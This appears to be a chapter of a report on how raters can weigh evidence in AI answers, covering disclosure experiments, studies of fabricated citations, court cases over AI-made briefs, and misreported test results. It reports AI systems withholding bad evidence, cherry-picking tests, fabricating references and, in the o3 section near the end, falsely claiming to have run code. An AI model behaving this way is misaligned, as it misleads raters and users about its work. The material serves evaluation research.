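Showing evidence can take a model computing time or space in an answer of limited length. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, analyse a sender that must pay a fee to have its evidence certified. If the sender can learn the quality for free and the fee isn't too high, it certifies only evidence above a threshold. This threshold equals the fee plus the receiver's estimate of quality when the sender stays silent. If quality is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the threshold is twice the fee. With a fee of 0.1, the sender stays silent about the worst fifth of answers, and with a fee of 0.5 or more it certifies nothing.

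The sender may also have to do work, such as running tests, to find out how good the answer is. Whitmeyer and Zhang find that the receiver does at least as well, and possibly better, when the sender gathers this evidence in secret. If the receiver can see that the sender ran no tests, it knows the sender isn't hiding bad results and has no reason to mark down its silence, so the sender can skip the tests. A rater who commits to rejecting untested programs avoids this problem, but the receiver in the model can't make such a commitment.

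A rater who is suspicious of silence also needs to know which way to adjust. With the four checks this is clear, because fewer passes are always worse. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, give an example in which the direction is unclear. A centrist incumbent, who cares only about keeping the job, knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would suit the voter better. Each is equally likely to be the better one. The voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from keeping the incumbent.

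If the incumbent says nothing and the voter stays at even odds, the voter keeps the incumbent. The voter could make the incumbent reveal the truth only by treating silence as strong evidence for one side. Gieczewski and Titova argue that this is implausible, because the incumbent has the same reason to keep quiet whichever side the truth favours. Similarly, a model that recommends a safe compromise could withhold a comparison of two bolder options. The rater might know that the comparison exists but not which option it favours.

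### Cherry-picked tests

Selective disclosure is harder to notice than silence, because the rater sees real evidence and may not realize that some is missing. Suppose that correct programs pass every test, and that a wrong program passes each test with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If the rater names three tests in advance, a wrong program passes all three with probability 0.5³, or 0.125. If the model instead runs ten tests and shows only three passes, a wrong program needs to pass at least three of the ten. It passes fewer than three in 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of results, so the model can show three passes with probability 968/1,024, or about 0.945.

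In the running example, with 100 correct programs and 200 wrong ones, the value of three passes depends on how many tests the model ran:

| Tests run | Chance that a wrong program can show three passes | Wrong programs that can do so | p after three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 25 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.656 | 131 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.945 | 189 | 0.35 |

The rater should approve if the model ran up to five tests and reject if it ran six or more. If the model ran ten tests, three passes hardly raise p above the initial one third. A rater who mistakes these passes for the results of three tests chosen in advance would approve about 289 programs, 189 of them wrong. That rater would be right 111 times, far less often than one who ignored the tests and rejected everything.

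The remaining seven results would almost settle whether the program is correct, since a wrong program passes all ten tests with a probability of about 0.001. If the rater knows that the model ran ten tests and has time to read ten results, unravelling works again, because the rater can count every missing result as a failure. Selection can mislead the rater when the rater doesn't know how many tests the model ran, or when the answer has room for only a few results.

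Real test results are less independent than coin tosses. A faulty program often fails on one kind of input and works on all others, so a model that picks the tests could avoid the fault completely. In the survey example, the formula is nearly right for a company with a million employees, so a test with that population would pass.

The same reasoning applies to genuine quotations. Suppose each passage on a topic has a 5% chance of seeming to support a false claim, perhaps because it concerns a special case. A passage that the rater picks at random will mislead 5% of the time, but a model that can search 100 such passages will find at least one misleading passage with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, if the passages are independent. The 5% is only an illustration, but a model with a large library to search can easily find misleading passages even if they are rare.

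### What people make of silence

Unravelling requires readers to distrust silence, and experiments suggest that many don't distrust it enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which an informed sender could disclose or withhold information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback.

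The senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld, so their withholding looks like a sensible response to trusting receivers. Training could produce the same behaviour in a model, even if the model has no expectations about its readers, if raters approve an answer with no test results more often than one that reports a failed test. Raters who never find out whether the answers they approved were correct also lack the feedback that helped the receivers.

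An answer can disclose one fact and omit another. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes than when they could disclose only one. They did so because they expected receivers to become suspicious of any missing information, especially if they disclosed only one of the two. But receivers did not become more sceptical. A rater who sees that a program is fast should wonder why the model left out its memory use, but this experiment suggests that many people would not.

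### Selection in the laboratory

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that compared staying silent with selecting which evidence to show. A computerised urn was red or yellow with equal probability. In a red urn, 45% of the balls carried the letter A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. In a yellow urn, the shares were 10%, 20%, 25% and 45%. The sender saw the urn's colour and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of those balls to the receiver. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this probability was higher, and receivers did better when it was more accurate.

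The experiment had six versions. The sender could show at most one ball or at most three, and had either exactly that many to choose from, or ten, or fifty. Receivers knew both the limit and how many balls the sender had. The 414 participants, students at two New York universities, each played 30 rounds of a single version, and the analysis covers the last 15.

Senders who had no choice of balls often hid bad ones. They showed 66% of the number allowed when the limit was one and 63% when it was three, whereas the theory predicts at least 78% and 73%. Senders with ten or fifty balls to choose from showed 95% to 100% of the number allowed, and picked mostly good ones. A rater who looked only for missing evidence would have found almost nothing to object to in these versions.

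Receivers noticed the difference but adjusted too little. When the sender had drawn only one ball and it was an A, they stated 82% on average, which was correct. When the sender had chosen the A from fifty balls, they stated 64%. A yellow urn yields at least one A in fifty draws 99.5% of the time, so if every sender had shown an A whenever possible, the correct answer would have been about 50%.

Across all messages, receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 percentage points when they saw one ball selected from fifty, and by 12 points when they saw three. With unselected balls, their average error was 5 points for one ball, and they made no significant error for three. When the sender could have shown everything and showed nothing, receivers were too optimistic by 10 to 15 points. Hidden and selected evidence therefore led to errors of similar size in each case, but selection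 caused more error overall because it happened much more often.

A larger pool does not always hurt the receiver. With ten draws, a red urn yields three or more As about 90% of the time and a yellow one about 7% of the time, so three As are strong evidence even though the sender picked them. With fifty draws, the figures are nearly 100% and 89%, so three As are very weak evidence. The results partly followed this pattern. The correlation between the true colour and the receiver's answer was 0.59 when the sender drew three balls and showed up to three, 0.62 with ten draws (not a significant rise), and 0.15 with fifty. Similarly, the strength of a test or quotation that a model selected depends on how easily the model could have found an equally good one for a wrong answer.

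In the version with three balls out of fifty, 17% of senders showed the best balls when the urn was red but avoided misleading ones when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. Their restraint made communication more informative than the theory predicts, but they earned 51 points per round on average, compared with 65 for senders who played close to the theory. Training a model on approval alone would discourage similar restraint, because restraint lowers the reward.

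Requiring senders in the experiment to always fill their quota would achieve little when there are many balls to choose from, because they already fill it. Asking for more evidence helps if the pool is small. With ten draws, raising the quota from one ball to three raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62, but with fifty draws it made no significant difference. So a rater who asks for three quotations instead of one may learn much more if the model had ten passages to choose from, but little more if it searched a whole library. Raters usually don't know the size of the pool, which makes their task harder than the students'.

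### Who chooses what to verify

In these games the receiver can read only what the sender shows. A rater may instead be able to choose one claim in an answer and check it. The economists Glazer and Rubinstein modelled this kind of checking in 2004, and in 2006 they modelled a sender who chooses what to prove. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested both models with 192 students in Nottingham.

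The sender got two cards with values from 1 to 9. A hand was good if the values added up to at least 11, which is true of 36 of the 81 possible hands. The sender stated both values, truthfully or not. In one version the sender then revealed one card, and in the other the receiver picked a card to see. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. The incentives matched those of the running example. Each student played only one version, for 30 rounds.

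Glazer and Rubinstein had shown that the best rule a receiver can fix in advance gives the same result in both versions. Under this rule, the receiver accepts every hand that contains a 7 or higher and rejects the rest. The receiver wrongly accepts 12 hands, such as a 7 with a 1, and wrongly rejects 3, such as a 6 with a 5. That makes the receiver right for 66 of the 81 hands, or 81%, compared with 56% for rejecting everything.

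The receiver gains nothing from choosing the card, because a sender with one high card can state its value truthfully and claim a lower value for the other. A receiver who checks the higher claim then sees the same card that the sender would have revealed.

In both versions, the students reported only about a fifth of bad hands truthfully. When senders claimed a good hand and chose which card to reveal, they revealed the higher card 96% of the time. When receivers chose, they checked the card claimed to be higher only 65% of the time. Receivers caught a false statement in 30% of their checks, whereas senders misstated the card they revealed less than 4% of the time. Even so, receivers made the right decision in 76.7% of cases when the sender chose and 78.2% when the receiver did, a difference that is not statistically significant.

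Receivers made different mistakes depending on who chose the evidence. They accepted bad hands with one high card 68% of the time when the sender chose and 44% when they chose themselves. They accepted bad hands without a high card 14% of the time when the sender chose and 23% when they chose themselves. Similarly, if a model selects the evidence for its answer, a rater could accept a wrong answer because one part of it is impressive. A rater who selects what to check catches more of these answers, but may check a weak claim, find it true and conclude too much from it.

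A rater who sees a quotation that the model selected should therefore assume it is the strongest evidence the model had, and ask whether it is good enough if everything unseen is weaker. Receivers in the card game often failed to reason this way. When a sender claimed a good hand and revealed a 6, receivers accepted more than 40% of the time, although rejecting was clearly better.

The results also suggest which claim to check when a receiver can check only one. Burdea and colleagues calculated how well different strategies would have done against the senders' actual behaviour. One strategy was to accept only if the sender claimed a good hand and the checked claim was true. A receiver using it would have been right 83% of the time by checking the higher claim, 79% by checking at random and 75% by checking the lower one. Checking the higher claim and also requiring that card to be at least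 a 7 would have raised the figure from 83% to 85%.

In an AI answer, the counterpart of the higher claim is the claim that would most strongly support the answer if it were true. But one check in this game covers half of the relevant facts, while one check of an answer with eleven claims leaves ten unchecked. The receivers also knew that there were exactly two cards, whereas the answer in the survey example never states its assumption of a practically unlimited population. A rater who chooses only among the stated claims would never check that assumption.

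## Quotations and citations

In a disclosure model, the sender can't forge evidence. A language model can forge a citation, because writing a reference in the correct format takes the same effort whether or not the source exists. What a citation is worth to a rater therefore depends on how much of it the rater checks. It amounts to four claims, each usually more expensive to check than the one before:

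1. The source exists.
2. The source contains the words that the answer quotes.
3. The source supports the claim that the answer attaches to it.
4. The source fairly represents what is known.

Suppose the handbook in the survey example is real and page 84 does advise using 0.5 when the true proportion is unknown. The quotation then supports the choice of 0.5, but not the conclusion that the company needs to survey 1,068 people. If page 85 explains the correction for small populations, the answer also misrepresents the handbook, even though the quotation is accurate. A rater who only checked that the sentence is in the book would miss both problems. To find them, the rater has to understand page 84 and read on to page 85, which the answer never mentioned.

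Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, propose a similar ranking for student dissertations. They advise examiners to check that every reference exists and has correct bibliographic details, but to check whether the source supports the claim only for a sample of references, because this takes much more work. Support is the last check in their ranking, while *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, adds a check of whether the source is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action.

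### Whether the source exists

A program can test a web address by requesting the page. If the request fails, either the page has gone offline or the model invented the address. A quarter of the web pages that existed between 2013 and 2023 have gone offline, according to a Pew Research Center study cited in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026).

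Rao and colleagues separated the two explanations with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If an address failed but the archive held a copy from any date, they counted it as expired. If the archive held no copy, they counted it as fabricated. They tested about 23,000 addresses from ten AI systems' answers to a set of 100 research questions. Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's addresses failed, and between 3.0% and 13.3% were fabricated by this definition. Five of the ten systems show the range:

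| System | Addresses | Expired | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Deep research agents search in many steps and then write a long report. The two in this test fabricated 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that ran a single search. But Gemini produced nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, so the pooled figure mostly reflects Gemini's rate. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight single-search models. The results therefore don't establish that deep research in general increases fabrication.

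The mix of expired and fabricated addresses among a system's dead links gives a clue to how it works. For four OpenAI models, all the dead links were fabricated, which suggests that the models wrote some addresses without retrieving the pages. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, as one would expect from a system that searches a slightly outdated index.

Rao and colleagues' method can overstate or understate fabrication, although they call their rates lower bounds. It counts a real page as fabricated if the page has gone offline and the archive never saved it, and it counts an invented address as working if the website answers every request with a general page.

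Dead links are also hard to identify when websites block automated requests. In a second test of 168,021 addresses from three models, websites refused access to between 6.6% and 17.0% of each model's addresses. Most of these belonged to academic publishers, and an audit with a real browser found that 99.7% of such pages were live. A checker that treated every refusal as a dead link would therefore penalise models for citing journals. GPT-5.1 took 18.2% of its citations from Reddit, which also limits automated requests, so its share of dead links could be anywhere from 8.5%, if all the Reddit links worked, to 26.7%, if none did.

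Rao and colleagues also gave three models urlhealth, an 83-line tool that runs this check and labels each address as live, expired, probably fabricated or unclear. The models answered 435 questions and could test and replace their links before finishing. The share of links in their answers that the tool found dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also called the tool, but it kept producing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links did not work.

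These final rates exclude addresses labelled unclear, which were 10% to 20% of those the models proposed. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclear addresses in a browser, 11% were dead. If the same share applies to GPT-5.1, unclear addresses add about two percentage points to its 0.6%. The reduction is still large. But the tool tests only whether a page responds, so a model could pass the test by replacing a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim.

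### References written from memory

A model without a search tool produces references from what it learned in training, and fabricates far more of them than a model with one. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. A program looked up the 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and scored each one's best match from 0 to 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. It accepted a reference as real if the match scored at least 80.

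The title score depends on the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the authors and year are right, a ratio of two thirds earns 40 of the 60 points, which is just enough, so a citation with a slightly misremembered title can still count as real.

By this test, the models fabricated 41.7% of the references, with rates ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably somewhat too high. In a recheck of 75 rejected references, a model with web search classified eight as real. It also classified as real 71 of 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79. Newer models did not always fabricate less. GPT-5 mini's rate was far below GPT-4o mini's 45.3%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was higher than Claude Haiku 3.5's 48.8%.

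Older studies found a similar spread. As Naser recounts, Walters and Wilder reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Linardon and colleagues later found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less well-known disorders. A rater therefore can't assume that a model's fabrication rate on one topic applies to another.

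Naser also asked the models the questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained one. This suggests that these models fabricated references because they were asked for them. Raters who reward references from a model that can't search would create a similar demand.

Looking up a bibliographic reference is easy to automate. Ali and Elawady took 100 citations from student dissertations and altered 20, making ten refer to works that don't exist and giving ten false details. With a simple prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten non-existent works and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. Both models caught only some of the false details. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that a rater with an ordinary AI assistant could catch most wholly invented references.

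A familiar author's name does little to show that a reference is real. Walters and Wilder found that invented references often combined real authors with titles they never wrote.

### Invented references in published research

Counting invented references in published papers is harder, because scholars also misspell titles and cite works that no database lists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated how common invented references are without deciding which ones are invented. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which hosts published biomedical articles.

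A first search by title left 4.9% of the references without a match. Zhao and colleagues then removed non-academic sources and corrected titles their software had misread, which reduced this to 1.54%. A final search in Google Scholar matched some of the rest. The share still unmatched was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and rose sharply from 2023. They treated the earlier share as the normal rate of human and technical errors, and attributed the excess to language models.

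In an invented example, 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025. The method would attribute 0.4% of all 2025 references to language models, or four of every 14 unmatched references. The calculation would not show which four.

By August 2025, the measured excess was 0.39% in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. That figure is less exact than it looks, because it assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old rate. But the excess was larger in fields and papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, which points to language models as a cause.

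These rates are much lower than Naser's, presumably because people still choose most references themselves and remove some of the invented ones. The invented references were also spread thinly across papers. In arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A reader therefore can't assume that every reference in a list is genuine just because most are. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the unmatched references were still there in the version published by a journal.

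### How much an existence check is worth

In the running example, checking only whether a cited source exists would not change the rater's decisions. Suppose each of the 300 answers rests on one web link and the model fabricates 13.3% of its links, the highest rate in the test by Rao and colleagues. Suppose also that all 40 fabricated links belong to wrong answers, which makes the check as useful as possible. The rater rejects those 40 answers. Of the remaining 260, 100 are correct, so p rises only from 0.33 to 0.38 and the rater still rejects them all.

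A check that every correct answer passes must eliminate at least 100 of the 200 wrong answers to raise p to one half. An existence check can do this only if at least half of the wrong answers cite fabricated sources, which may happen when a model cites from memory. A rater learns less from finding that a page is real as models get better at citing real pages.

### Whether the source contains the quoted words

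If the rater has the source as searchable text, a program can look for the quotation in a fraction of a second. It should ignore differences in spacing, capitals and punctuation, because these often change when somebody copies text from a printed page. A long exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

A failed search for a quotation is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the text may be behind a paywall, the scan may contain recognition errors, or the model may have quoted another edition or translation. A successful search can also mislead if the quotation omits words. If an answer quotes a handbook as saying that a formula "is … suitable for small populations", a program can find both fragments even if the missing word is "not".

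Lawyers have an advantage here because they can search very large collections of rulings at once. In *An v. Archblock*, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) examined a court filing that attributed this sentence to an earlier ruling: "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." The ruling existed, but it concerned a request for an arrest warrant and didn't contain the sentence. The judge couldn't find the sentence in any other case, in Delaware or elsewhere. The same filing cited another real ruling for a point that it didn't make, an error that a search for quoted words would not have exposed.

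Much less is known about how often models fabricate quotations than about how often they fabricate sources. Rao and colleagues describe fabricated quotations as a separate failure that still needs systematic study. When a model paraphrases instead of quoting, readers can't check the claim by searching the source for its exact wording. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of citation mistakes by deep research agents, therefore recommends that annotators search for several paraphrases of a claim's key terms. If all of these searches fail, the annotator still has to read the source to see whether it makes the claim in other words.

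### Whether the source supports the claim

Judging whether a source supports an answer requires comparing the meaning of the two texts. For example, the source may report a correlation where the answer asserts a cause, or a result for adults where the answer mentions children. Because experts are expensive, researchers now often give this task to a language model, but the results depend heavily on the scoring rules.

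One choice in scoring citations is how to count partial support. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each claim-source pair 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. Suppose one report has five fully supported claims and five unsupported ones, and a second has ten partially supported claims. Both reports average 0, but the share of fully supported claims is 50% in the first and zero in the second.

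Error rates also depend on whether researchers count statements or whole answers. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built an automatic checker called SourceCheckup and tested seven models on 800 medical questions, with about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Doctors' independent assessments supported its results. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. The share is higher for whole answers because a single unsupported statement makes an answer fail. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with three statements would be fully supported only 34% of the time.

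In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 more recent models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program paired the report's sentences with the linked pages and checked whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the stated facts.

For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the share that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to relevant pages, but only 48% supported the facts, so a rater who opened a link and checked only the topic would have learned little about whether the page did. Here too, newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 54%, compared with 77% for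 Opus 4.5.

More searching made support worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make before writing:

| Maximum tool calls | Support, GPT-5.4 | Support, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links still worked and pages were still relevant in at least 92% of cases, so a rater who made only these quick checks would not have noticed the decline. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model combining many sources is more likely to attribute a fact to the wrong one. Another possible reason is that longer research leads to more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong.

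The absolute figures may be too low. The judge marked a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. The program applied a link at the end of a passage to all preceding sentences without a link, including some that the link may not have been intended to cover. The judge also compared each page with the whole claim. If the claim is that sales rose in France and fell in Spain, and the answer cites one page for each country, both pages can fail even though together they support the claim. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it.

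DeepResearch Bench found much higher citation accuracy, from 78% to 94%, according to Rao and colleagues. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from that benchmark, but the two studies tested different systems with different rules, so the gap doesn't show which is right. The higher figures also assume that the cited pages can be retrieved. For Gemini's deep research agent, 18.5% of links were dead. If a model had that share of dead links and supported 90% of its claims when the page was available, a reader could confirm only about 73% of all its claims.

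These rates are too imprecise to apply to a new answer, but they all show that a working link to a relevant page often fails to establish the claim. When it fails, the claim may still be true, but the citation gives the rater no more reason to believe it than the bare assertion would.

A support check can be much more useful in the running example than an existence check. Suppose 90% of the correct answers pass it, and 20% of the wrong ones pass because the model found a misleading passage. Then 90 correct and 40 wrong answers pass, so p is 0.69 for this group. If the rater approves these and rejects the others, the decision is right for 250 of the 300 answers.

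### A correction that removed the quotation marks

A lawyer in Delaware showed how easily a writer can turn a claim about exact words into one that is harder to check. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief on 22 January 2026 that he had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer acknowledged the next day that he had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected brief.

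The judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026), found that the correction had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions. For example, the corrected brief still cited the 2002 ruling *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the principle that people who manage an organisation on others' behalf almost always have financial interests aligned with it. The ruling concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain this principle.

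When a sentence is in quotation marks, an opponent can search the ruling for it and show that it isn't there. Once the marks are gone, the opponent has to read the ruling and explain why it doesn't support the proposition, and the writer can reply that this is a matter of interpretation. The lawyer defended the brief this way, writing to the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Anyone with a legal database could confirm in a minute that the authorities were real, but refuting the claim that they supported the arguments required reading the rulings.

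The opposing lawyers had the skill and a strong motive to read the sources, but a rater with ten minutes and no stake in the answer usually has neither. If raters search for quoted words but don't read the sources, they will catch false quotations but miss false paraphrases, and training on their approval would then favour paraphrase.

In July, the judge ordered the lawyer and his firm to explain why she should not sanction them, and asked specifically why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions. In November, she ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not sanction the firm, as Brinsa reported in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). The lawyer evidently knew the risk, since he chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and firm policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

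Other courts have imposed heavier penalties for fabricated precedents. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found in the patent case *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock* that five lawyers had broken procedural rules by signing documents with fabricated and misrepresented authorities. Only one had used AI to prepare the material. The fines totaled $12,000, according to ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with 12000 fine for AI generated submissions*.

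In both cases, the lawyers were liable because they had signed the filings. In a US court, a lawyer's signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law, so the lawyer can be penalized if somebody discovers a false citation. An AI model makes no such certification, and a false citation lowers its reward only if a rater notices.

### Whether the citation represents what is known

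Suppose that ten trials have tested a treatment and nine found no benefit. A model that cites only the tenth can name a real paper and accurately quote it and describe its result, but the answer still misleads a reader who assumes this trial is typical. This is selective disclosure, as with the cherry-picked tests, and reading the cited paper more closely won't reveal it.

The rater has to look at what the answer left out, and there is no obvious place to stop. *When fluency outpaces provenance* suggests considering a source's study design, recency, population, and institutional authority. Software can help with some of this, such as comparing dates or checking whether a journal has retracted a paper or a higher court has overturned a ruling. A recent systematic review, if one exists, can save the rater much of the remaining work. But when the evidence conflicts, even experts may disagree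 about what a fair selection is.

Models seem to favour famous work consistently. In Naser's test, GPT-5 mini's real references had a median of 1,036 citations, and 91.8% of them were free to read. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers with unmatched references, the genuine references tended to cite more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in similar papers did. That finding is only suggestive, because authors who leave invented references in their papers may also choose their genuine ones differently.

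A famous source is often a sensible choice, but a model that prefers famous sources may miss a later, little-known paper that corrects one of them. Some ways of checking that a reference exists could strengthen this preference. Naser found that when at least three models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time, so agreement between models is an easy way to screen references. But models are most likely to agree on well-known works. A rater who relied on this filter would remove many invented references, along with genuine ones that only a careful search would have found.

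## Code and test results

A rater may struggle to obtain a cited source, but an answer that relies on a program usually includes it, and a rater with the right software can run it. Often, though, the rater has only the model's account of its tests. The value of a test result depends on who ran the tests, who recorded the outcome and what the tests could detect.

### From unrun code to a rater's own run

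Code that nobody has run gives the rater the least evidence. A programmer can find some mistakes by reading it, but code that reads well may not start, for example because it relies on a function that doesn't exist.

If the model adds the sentence "all tests pass" and nothing else, the rater has only cheap talk to go with the code.

A log shows which commands ran and what they printed. It is better evidence than the model's statement that its code passed the tests, but only if other software recorded the log and the model could not alter it. A model can write text that looks like a log, complete with test names and running times, as easily as it can invent a reference. A genuine log must also come from the version of the program that the rater received, since agents sometimes change a program after the last test.

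Software can record events wrongly too, especially if it uses a language model to interpret them. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, had one model play a text adventure while another translated its messages into moves. In one game the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the translating model recorded this, with 75% confidence, as a declaration that the quest was complete. In one series of games, the player had clearly given 245 of the 256 final verdicts recorded.

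A rater who runs the tests doesn't need to rely on anyone's report of the results. A successful run shows that this version of the program passes these tests on the rater's computer. A failure needs a closer look, because that computer may lack something the program requires.

The rater can also try inputs that the model did not choose. In the survey example, if the rater enters a margin of error of 1 percentage point, the program returns a sample size of 9,604 for a company with 2,000 employees. Even a rater who knows no statistics can see that something is wrong with the formula. The model's tests could easily have missed this, for example if they checked only that the program reproduces the formula for margins of 3 and 5 points.

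### What a pass is worth

Suppose the 300 answers in the running example are programs, 100 of them correct and 200 wrong. Correct programs pass all the tests, and the tests catch 80% of the wrong ones, so 160 wrong programs fail and 40 pass. For a rater who sees the real results, a pass gives

p = 100 / (100 + 40) = 0.71.

This rater approves the 140 programs that passed, rejects the rest and is right about 260 of the 300.

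Now suppose the rater sees only the model's reports, and the model reports 30% of failures as passes. That adds 48 wrong programs to the apparent passes, so a reported pass gives

p = 100 / (100 + 40 + 48) = 0.53.

The rater still approves programs that the model reports as passing, but gains little by doing so. If the model reports every failure as a pass, all 300 programs have the same report and p returns to one third.

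| What the rater has | Programs with a pass | p after a pass | Correct decisions out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that nobody has run | none | no pass to go on | 200 |
| A report, if every failure becomes a pass | 300 | 0.33 | 200 |
| A report, if 30% of failures become passes | 188 | 0.53 | 212 |
| A reliable log, or the rater's own run | 140 | 0.71 | 260 |

When test results are reported honestly, a rater who uses them makes 60 more correct decisions than one who rejects everything. Misreporting 30% of failures removes four fifths of that gain.

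If the tests catch a share d of the wrong programs and the model reports a share m of the failures as passes, the reports expose a share d(1 − m) of the wrong programs. Here d is 0.8 and m is 0.3, so the reports are as informative as accurate reports from tests that catch only 56% of wrong programs. When one third of programs are correct, the reports must expose at least half of the wrong ones to raise p to one half. With tests that catch 80%, the rater can therefore act on reported passes as long as m is at most 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 37.5%. With tests that catch 60%, the limit is about 17%.

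The result is the same if the model skips tests instead of concealing failures. Suppose it skips them for 30% of programs and reports a pass each time. The correct programs among these would have passed anyway, and 48 of the wrong ones would have failed, so p is again 0.53. The rater needs some idea of how often the model either conceals a failure or skips the tests, but doesn't need to know which it did.

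### False reports of work done

Transluce, a research organisation, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. It reported in *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025) that the model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In some conversations, o3 said it had run the code on its own laptop. When a user found an error in the supposed results, the model tended to defend its claim to have run the code, for example by blaming a copying mistake.

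OpenAI itself acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). (A system card is a developer's report on the testing of a new model.) As one possible cause it named training with fallible graders, since a model that fools the grader earns a high reward. When OpenAI trained GPT-5, it therefore included tasks that the model could not complete, such as programming tasks that needed a missing network connection, and rewarded the model for admitting this. It then measured how often answers misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions:

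| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about an image that was missing | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training tasks, so they may overstate how much more honest GPT-5 was elsewhere. If the programming figures were the share of test failures that each model reported as passes, a reported pass in the running example would give p = 0.46 for o3 and 0.60 for GPT-5. A rater should then reject o3's programs and approve GPT-5's. The comparison is rough because being unable to do a task differs from failing a test.

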